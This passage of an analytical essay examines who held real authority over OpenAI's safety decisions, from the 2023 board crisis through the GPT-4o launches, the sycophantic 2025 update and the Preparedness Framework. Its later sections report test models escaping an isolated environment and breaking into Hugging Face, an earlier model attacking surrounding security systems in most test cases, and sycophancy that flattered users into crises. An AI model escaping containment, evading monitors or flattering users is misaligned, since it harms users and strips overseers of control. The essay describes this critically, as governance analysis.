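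After speaking with Altman, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

Several accounts of the trial leave out that ending or contradict it. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) tells the story without mentioning the review. Piedmont Exedra repeated a claim by Musk's lawyer Steven Molo that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review. Tasha McCauley, a former director, also named GPT-4 Turbo when she testified about Altman's false claim of a legal exemption. If she and Murati meant the same model, as seems likely, Molo's version is wrong. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* places McCauley's story in India, confusing it with Microsoft's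 earlier release.

Murati could testify that the two men's accounts did not match, but not why. Altman may have lied, or he may have misunderstood his lawyers. Either way, he could keep a model from the safety board without overruling it, as long as a colleague believed that the rules did not apply. Murati was senior enough to question the general counsel and send the model for review herself, which a junior engineer with the same doubts might have found much harder. If exemptions had counted only when written down and signed by a lawyer, the outcome would have depended less on who heard the claim.

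### Why the directors acted

On paper, OpenAI's directors were in a strong position. In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* (2023), Altman explained that the for-profit company was subject to the nonprofit's mission, whose principal beneficiary was humanity, not the investors. Most directors had to be independent, and the independent directors held no shares in OpenAI.

McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, told the court that this arrangement worked only if management kept the directors informed. She said the directors did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" in the information they received.

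By the autumn of 2023, the directors had another source in Murati, who had been complaining for at least a year. In a September 2022 document, which she apparently gave to Altman, she wrote that constant panic about projects was causing chaos, and that Altman thought it "didn't matter" how the company reached its $100 million revenue target. She later passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Sutskever wrote the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other.

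According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner said there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. She described a pattern that included resistance to the board's oversight. In one example, after Toner co-wrote a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to resign from the board. McCauley denied having said so.

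Another example was Altman's conflict of interest over OpenAI's startup fund. He had not been entirely candid with the directors about his interest in it. The courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) present this as the primary reason for the dismissal, which is hard to reconcile with Toner's testimony that there was no single cause. The directors had handled an earlier conflict in the usual way. When OpenAI considered buying energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman both had a stake, the two men disclosed their stakes and did not vote. Zilis still disliked the deal, but she and the other directors could take those stakes into account when they judged it.

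People disagree about how much the dismissal was about safety. Murati testified that her own problem with Altman was the chaos he created, not safety. But during the crisis she texted him that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". Both accounts may be right, since people who believe a technology could be extremely dangerous may treat doubts about its chief executive's honesty as a safety problem, even if they have no complaint about any particular product.

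### How the directors lost

On 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, four of the six directors, signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he then quit the company.

The four had prepared in private. Toner acknowledged in her deposition that they had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at either man's personnel file, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor. The secrecy prevented Altman from organising against them beforehand, but it also meant that the people whose cooperation they needed heard about the decision when everyone else did, with almost no explanation.

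McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Executives and other industry leaders publicly backed Altman, and hundreds of employees joined an online campaign for his return. Over the weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI. They chose Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati.

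Murati's support mattered because she had supplied some of the evidence against Altman and was now interim chief executive. According to Toner, Murati told the directors she would stay only if they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling her staff what she had told the directors. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Instead, Murati exchanged 78 text messages with Altman in 14 hours, starting on the Sunday evening, about whether he could come back. She told him she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could help undo the dismissal.

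Nadella offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees to work under Altman at Microsoft. He testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band" and feared that they would otherwise start a new company. To reassure customers who worried that OpenAI would disappear, he said publicly that Microsoft was below, above and around it, meaning that Microsoft supplied the computing power for the models, the products built on them, and the programming interface through which customers used them.

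More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had written the memo and voted for the dismissal, also signed. That Monday, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were close to getting the directors to resign.

By 21 November, Altman was asking Microsoft executives what they thought of possible new directors, according to court filings reported by GeekWire. Microsoft had no formal role in choosing them, and Nadella has said he did not want a board seat for Microsoft. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Campbell told the court she was worried that the new directors lacked the same experience with safety.

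### Why the staff signed

The dismissal coincided with a tender offer in which employees could sell some of their shares to investors. If OpenAI collapsed, those shares would be worth little, and many employees would lose a large part of their savings. They therefore had a strong reason to resist a decision that might ruin the company. The directors who made the decision included outsiders who held no shares, which protected their judgement from financial temptation.

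Some staff surely signed for the money or out of devotion to Altman, but the signatories who later explained themselves in court said they were worried about the company's survival. Campbell said she signed because she feared that OpenAI would disintegrate and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati testified that it was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

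Murati and Sutskever were not typical employees, and they were explaining an awkward reversal more than two years later, but their testimony shows that people could sign the letter while distrusting Altman. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how many employees wanted OpenAI to survive than of how many approved of the way he ran it. Each new signature also made the company's collapse more likely if the directors held out, which gave the remaining staff more reason to sign.

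Fear of losing equity may also have kept people quiet afterwards. Fortune (2024) reported that departing employees could lose their shares if they broke an unusual agreement not to criticise the company. This may partly explain why some of the most detailed accounts emerged only when lawyers could compel witnesses to answer.

### Altman's and OpenAI's account

Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest, and that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he also argued that OpenAI could not have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI without a for-profit structure. Campbell partly supported this argument by acknowledging that building AGI would probably need significant funding.

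Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that OpenAI presented the lawsuit as an attempt to damage a competitor. Its lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Her opinion made it harder for Musk to present himself as the defender of safety, but it has no bearing on whether Microsoft skipped the review in India or whether Altman misinformed Murati.

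OpenAI had also commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, examined 30,000 documents, and found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the earlier directors had led to the dismissal. The new board then unanimously endorsed Altman and Brockman as leaders, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). The finding is consistent with both sides' accounts, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive whether or not he is honest.

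The best argument in Altman's favour may be how the directors reached their decision. They relied heavily on complaints from two of his senior colleagues, one of whom they then chose to replace him, and they never asked him to respond. Even if every complaint was accurate, employees who saw only a one-sentence reason for the dismissal could not have known that.

### What the directors' formal authority was worth

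Until the autumn of 2023, the outside directors were like the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model who has formal authority but lacks information. Altman could decide to launch ChatGPT because the directors did not know about it in time to object. Sutskever's memo and Murati's complaints then gave them information that had not passed through Altman. They used it to dismiss him, the most drastic step open to them, but he was reinstated within days.

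Ignorance of Altman's conduct cannot explain the directors' defeat. Aghion and Tirole assume that whatever the principal chooses will happen, but the directors' decision depended on employees staying, Microsoft supplying computers, and a successor defending it. The directors had formal authority over the post of chief executive but not over any of these. They also knew little about how staff and Microsoft would react, and acting in secret kept them from finding out beforehand.

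Weber's view that lasting authority needs people to believe in its legitimacy fits the case better. In the letter, the staff attacked "the process" by which the directors had dismissed Altman. By demanding that the directors reverse the decision, they treated it as real, but they refused to work under it. Altman need not have had the charismatic authority that Weber described. Campbell's testimony suggests that fear of collapse could have led the staff to refuse even if they felt no devotion to him.

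The board's formal right still had some value. Altman could have accepted Microsoft's offer and rebuilt his team there, but he spent days bargaining for the directors' consent to his return. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, kept his seat on the board, and Altman did not regain his own until March 2024, after the investigation.

Real authority did not always favour a faster launch either. Murati had no known right to overrule Altman on whether a model needed review, but she sent one to the Deployment Safety Board after he told her this was unnecessary. She could do so because she controlled how the work was done and did not need anyone's permission to take extra precautions.

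The directors had no such easy way to intervene because, as far as the testimony shows, nobody brought any of the three releases to them for a decision. They could only judge Altman's conduct afterwards. Delaying a launch might have cost OpenAI a few weeks of sales, but dismissing its chief executive put the whole company at risk, and hundreds of employees had good reasons to oppose his dismissal whatever they thought of the launch.

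## OpenAI's consumer releases: GPT-4o and its 2025 update

Six months after Altman's return, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handled text, images and sound and powered ChatGPT. It was the first big launch to which OpenAI could apply the Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework. Safety staff therefore had a recognised role in the decision, but very little time to carry it out.

### One week of testing in May 2024

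Three people told the Washington Post that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The testers fit their work into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave a milder account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that this was "not the best way to do it". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.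 It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to read the results.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan was a better safeguard than the story about the party suggests, because a bad result could change which model OpenAI launched without cancelling the event. But the plan depended on somebody recognising a bad result within days, and OpenAI had warned the group responsible for this that it would be short of time. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass anyway. As with the GPT-4 release in India, the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done with a model that frightened its testers.

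The Post's sources did not say which leader chose the date, but plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame Altman. Florida, which sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleges that safety staff demanded more time and that Altman personally overruled them, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Families suing over deaths and other harms allege that he ordered a launch on 13 May after learning that Google planned to unveil its Gemini model the next day, as IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reported. These are one side's allegations, but if proved, they would establish that Altman put the schedule ahead of testing. The complaints also cite the preparedness team's admission that testing was "squeezed", but this seems to be the representative's remark to the Post, not a second source.

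### The evidence before the April 2025 update

OpenAI kept revising GPT-4o after its launch. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular, and adjusts the model to produce more responses that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they weakened the main signal,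 which had been limiting flattery.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the 2025 update to GPT-4o. His staff made many versions and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One, known internally as HH, did best with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the choice in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

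| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, scored before users see the model | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B tests | A small share of users try different versions | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
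| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Flattery and undue agreement | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

The two accounts differ over how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the complaint was explicit on Slack but vague in the formal feedback, in which case somebody weighing the evidence would have seen the vague version.

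### Why the numbers won

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI used "we" throughout its account, so the public doesn't know who made the decision or whether anyone from the Model Behavior team was present.

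There was a case for launching. Testers who have spent months shaping a chatbot's voice may dislike any change to it, and they may not share the public's taste. If OpenAI stopped every time a tester felt uneasy, it would release few updates. The user test also measured what people did with the model.

However, the user test measured something that flattery improves. Suppose the testers' unease leads a manager to think there is a 50% chance that HH flatters too much, and that an honest improvement would win the test 60% of the time and a flattering version 90% of the time. If HH wins, the manager should raise the estimate to 60% (0.45 ÷ 0.75). These figures are invented, but the estimate should rise after a win whenever flattery makes a win more likely. OpenAI should therefore have become more suspicious of HH after the good result, but it took the result as a reason to discount the testers.

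This mistake was easier to make because OpenAI put weight on how often users returned. Turley told the Times that tracking how often people used ChatGPT had been controversial inside OpenAI in early 2023, when researchers cared more about whether a demonstration was impressive. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week was an important yardstick. The Model Behavior team had no comparable figure because OpenAI's sycophancy tests were still in development. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so there was little technical obstacle to having one.

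In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior accepts the recommendation of an informed subordinate. OpenAI's managers thought they were informed, because they had favourable results from an experiment on real users. Specialists have little real authority over a manager who believes he already has better information than they do.

OpenAI could also have delayed the update. It expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it had no public deadline to meet. A few more days of testing might have turned the testers' feeling into evidence that could be weighed against the quantitative results.

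### The withdrawal and the new launch rules

Users complained at once. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

That version, GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Altman acknowledged in a post that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using it. In August, the company replaced it as the default with GPT-5, a less validating model. OpenAI was able to reverse the release within days, but the rollback removed only the worst of the flattery.

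The company explained itself twice. In the first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training, more user testing and more evaluations. It did not mention that its own testers had been uneasy. The fuller post of 2 May did, and it contained the more important promises:

- OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, treating deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block it.
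- It would block a launch on qualitative evidence or rough measurements even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

Under these rules, a tester's unease can be grounds for stopping a release. But OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behaviour, or whether a tester could withhold approval. If the person who approves the behaviour is also responsible for the number of daily users, the same evidence could lead to the same decision again.

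### Below the catastrophic threshold

OpenAI had published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April, ten days before it finished releasing HH. The framework deals with "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement this closely.

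Emotional dependence on a chatbot is plausible, but it fits the framework's other criteria badly. OpenAI had no launch test for it in April 2025. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Those are grave harms, and reporters will not have found every case, but the known total is far below the framework's threshold. The problem was also not new. In 2020, OpenAI staff had argued about Replika, an AI companion app that ran on the company's technology and to which some users became deeply attached. Dependence also usually builds up over weeks, which gives a company time to change the model.

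The same revision removed persuasion from the framework, though it was perhaps the most similar to flattery of the risks OpenAI had named. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

OpenAI reasonably set the bar this high so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention, and it wrote that its other safety work covered lesser harms. Experts on pathogens are also not obviously the right people to judge whether a chatbot is too eager to please. But the other safety work had a similar gap. The tests that could block an ordinary launch dealt mostly with malicious users, not with the harm a sycophantic model can do to the person using it.

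A tester who found that HH could help to make a biological weapon could have raised it through a formal process, in which the Safety Advisory Group advised the leadership, though the leadership could reject that advice. The Model Behavior team had only a Slack channel for raising concerns about how the model behaved more generally. OpenAI admitted after the rollback that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the risks it already tracked. The testers in 2025 could see the problem but had no formal power to act on it, whereas the safety staff in 2024 had a formal process but too few days to use it.

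Meanwhile, OpenAI had been collecting evidence on dependence. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* reports that the company's safety document for the model recorded early users' language that "might indicate forming connections with the model". OpenAI then studied the question with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely people may use it more, but it was a reason to be wary of treating frequent use as a sign of quality.

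In October 2025, six months after HH, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

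### Adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversation to verified adults, which OpenAI had banned since 2021. He defended the plan against critics by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He had also suggested that explicit content would probably bring growth and revenue.

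OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users. When the council met company representatives in January 2026, it learned that OpenAI was going ahead with its plan to allow erotica. The members objected unanimously, according to *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. They feared that users would become dependent and that children would get access. OpenAI's own staff had listed compulsive use and emotional overreliance among the risks. The company's system for estimating age had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time, and roughly 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI answered that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system could be foolproof.

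Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, also opposed the plan. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, telling her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reported that she called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI says her opposition was unrelated to her dismissal, according to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. The public evidence does not show who is right. Colleagues who knew only that she had opposed the plan and was then dismissed might still have become more careful about objecting.

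OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March, saying other products came first, and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from all three groups. OpenAI said it wanted research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). But it was also shifting its focus to business customers, the reason it had given for closing its video app, Sora, days earlier. The advisers may have succeeded partly because the feature no longer suited OpenAI's commercial plans. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026.

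## OpenAI, 2025 to 2026: written decision rules and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI never said publicly who approved the flattering update to GPT-4o. It does have written rules about who decides when there are risks of severe harm, in Appendix B of the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The chief executive makes the final decision with advice from a safety group, and the board can overrule it. In September 2026 OpenAI released its first model at "Critical", the framework's highest level of capability. Later that month it held back the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, without saying who made the decision.

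### Who decides under Appendix B

OpenAI uses the term "OpenAI Leadership" for the chief executive or anyone the chief executive designates. The framework divides the work as follows.

| Who | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Reads the test reports, judges a model's capabilities and remaining risks, and recommends what to do | Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may reject its advice |
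| SAG chair | Makes any final decision the group needs | Leadership appoints the chair and expects to rotate the post |
| OpenAI Leadership | Makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and which risks to accept; provides resources for the safety work | The board may reverse its decisions |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Sees how the process works, reviews decisions, requires reports | The framework gives the power of reversal to the board, not to the committee |
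| Board of directors | Reverses a decision or orders a different course | Nobody has to consult it before a launch |
| Any employee | Reports suspected breaches; can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's advice | OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information |

The SAG must therefore be informed about a launch and can make a recommendation, but it cannot delay or veto the launch. OpenAI stated "for the avoidance of doubt" that leadership can decide without the SAG, which has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership chooses each year whether to reappoint the members, so they are more like Weber's ordinary officials, who depend on a superior's opinion, than like his judges.

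This design can be defended because one identifiable person answers for each launch, and specialists can't delay a product indefinitely over a risk that testing can't resolve. But the person who decides also appoints the advisers, controls their resources, and has strong reasons to want growth. Only the board can overrule that person, and three of the four OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats after he was reinstated.

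Under the 2025 rules, the SAG does decide two things itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it determines whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The second power would have been useful when Altman told Murati that a model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board, although leadership could presumably bypass the SAG on this question too.

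### An imaginary model, step by step

Suppose OpenAI plans to release Larch, a frontier model that can write and run software without supervision. The framework covers Larch, as it does every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It can also cover powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights.

Staff first put Larch through automated tests. They use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI has already set the scores that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. Larch exceeds the score for "High" capability in cybersecurity, and staff send the SAG a Capabilities Report.

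The SAG can decide that Larch has reached High, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts. It asks for a study, and the experts confirm that Larch can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI has to secure the model against theft and build safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Before its own staff use Larch on a large scale, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model causing harm that nobody asked for.

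The staff then write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways Larch could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The SAG can recommend the launch, request more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest other conditions. OpenAI wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In this case, the SAG finds that the filters miss too many attacks and recommends offering Larch only to vetted security companies.

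The chief executive can accept that recommendation, or reject it and launch Larch to everyone the next morning. OpenAI has to document the SAG's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The company also promises to publish its own reasons for major launches, but not the SAG's advice, so the public might never learn that the chief executive had rejected it. The Safety and Security Committee could demand the reports and the board could reverse the launch, but the framework sets no waiting period, so Larch might already have millions of users.

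If Larch had instead reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI would have had to halt further development, even with no launch planned, until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

### How the rules have changed

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, a month after Altman's dismissal and return. Under that version, it set up the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that the board could hold back a model that the company's leaders considered safe. The 2025 revision kept this power.

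The limit on what leadership could release changed more. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate protections. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because under the old rules staff tested the model again with its safeguards on, so good safeguards could lower the rating of a very capable model. OpenAI came to regard that method as flawed, since it reveals little about how well each safeguard would hold up. Still, an outsider can more easily check whether a company kept to a fixed limit than whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

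OpenAI said it dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had no operational role in its work, which is odd if "medium" had been the highest rating allowed for release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warned readers not to rely on the company's list of changes because it was incomplete.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework itself is more guarded, and lets OpenAI lower its safeguards only if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Leadership decides whether these conditions are met, so it can cite a rival's launch as a reason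 to lower safeguards within the safety process as well as outside it.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory.

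The new document hardly changes who decides within OpenAI. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and to write down why it considers the risks acceptable. It refers readers back to Appendix B for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. A regulator could therefore fault OpenAI for launching a model without a written justification, but probably not for rejecting the SAG's advice, because the rules allow that. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee these risks.

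Different people control the revision of the two documents. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides on them, so the chief executive can rewrite the rules for their own decisions. OpenAI's lawyers run the revision of the Frontier Governance Framework and present important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which does not require the consent of either body.

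In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The new version is not among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page, so the April 2025 rules still seem to be the latest published ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, gives a more recent outline of its practice. It says that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, that staff "may" take the results to the SAG, and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. Under Appendix B, the SAG reviews every deployment that the framework covers. The "may" could be loose wording in a summary, but if OpenAI meant it literally, the SAG has less authority than before.

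### Safety staff move into research

In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, the work of testing for catastrophic risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Altman called him "by far the best candidate".

In July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which drew on a Wired report, Chen wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models,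 products and launches.

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, then added the denial and admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment first. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now take charge of different dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a team.

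Constantin argued that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that all these leaders report to Jain, so one person should have that view. The spokesperson did not mention a head of preparedness, the post Scandinaro had taken six months earlier. An overall view matters because the risks interact. OpenAI's framework says that a model able to hack past the company's monitoring could undermine the safeguards against every other risk. The SAG is supposed to weigh all the risks, but it depends on what the separate groups report.

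The best argument for placing safety staff inside research is that they learn about problems while they are still easy to fix. A separate team that first sees a finished model can recommend little except delay or filters, whereas staff who work with the people training it can ask for different data, different scoring or a pause. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to changes of this kind. Better information should also give safety staff more real authority, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Specialists who share a manager with the people they advise may also find it easier to get their changes adopted than the specialists Dalton described.

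However, Glaese manages both the research and safety teams, and she earns credit for more capable models. She therefore has a conflict of interest if she has to decide whether a promising training run is safe enough to continue. When the teams had separate heads, such a dispute was between the two of them, and somebody above them had to hear it. Now Glaese may settle it before the chief executive, the SAG or the board learns that anyone disagreed. Fama and Jensen would object that the people who propose a model are too close to the people who approve it.

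Neither argument requires all safety staff to be in one group. OpenAI could keep the people who make models safer inside research and have a different group, with its own budget and access to the board, judge whether that work succeeded. It could also embed outside assessors, who would see the work early without depending on OpenAI's managers for promotion. The SAG is formally the separate group, but it advises the leadership that appoints it.

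### The first Critical model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in another model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

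Eleven days later, OpenAI announced the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks, was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Glaese told reporters that the training runs had to meet the new requirements before going ahead, and "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

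The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer it was running on. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

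OpenAI had reasonable evidence for this judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI added monitors that could stop the model mid-task, and at first limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers.

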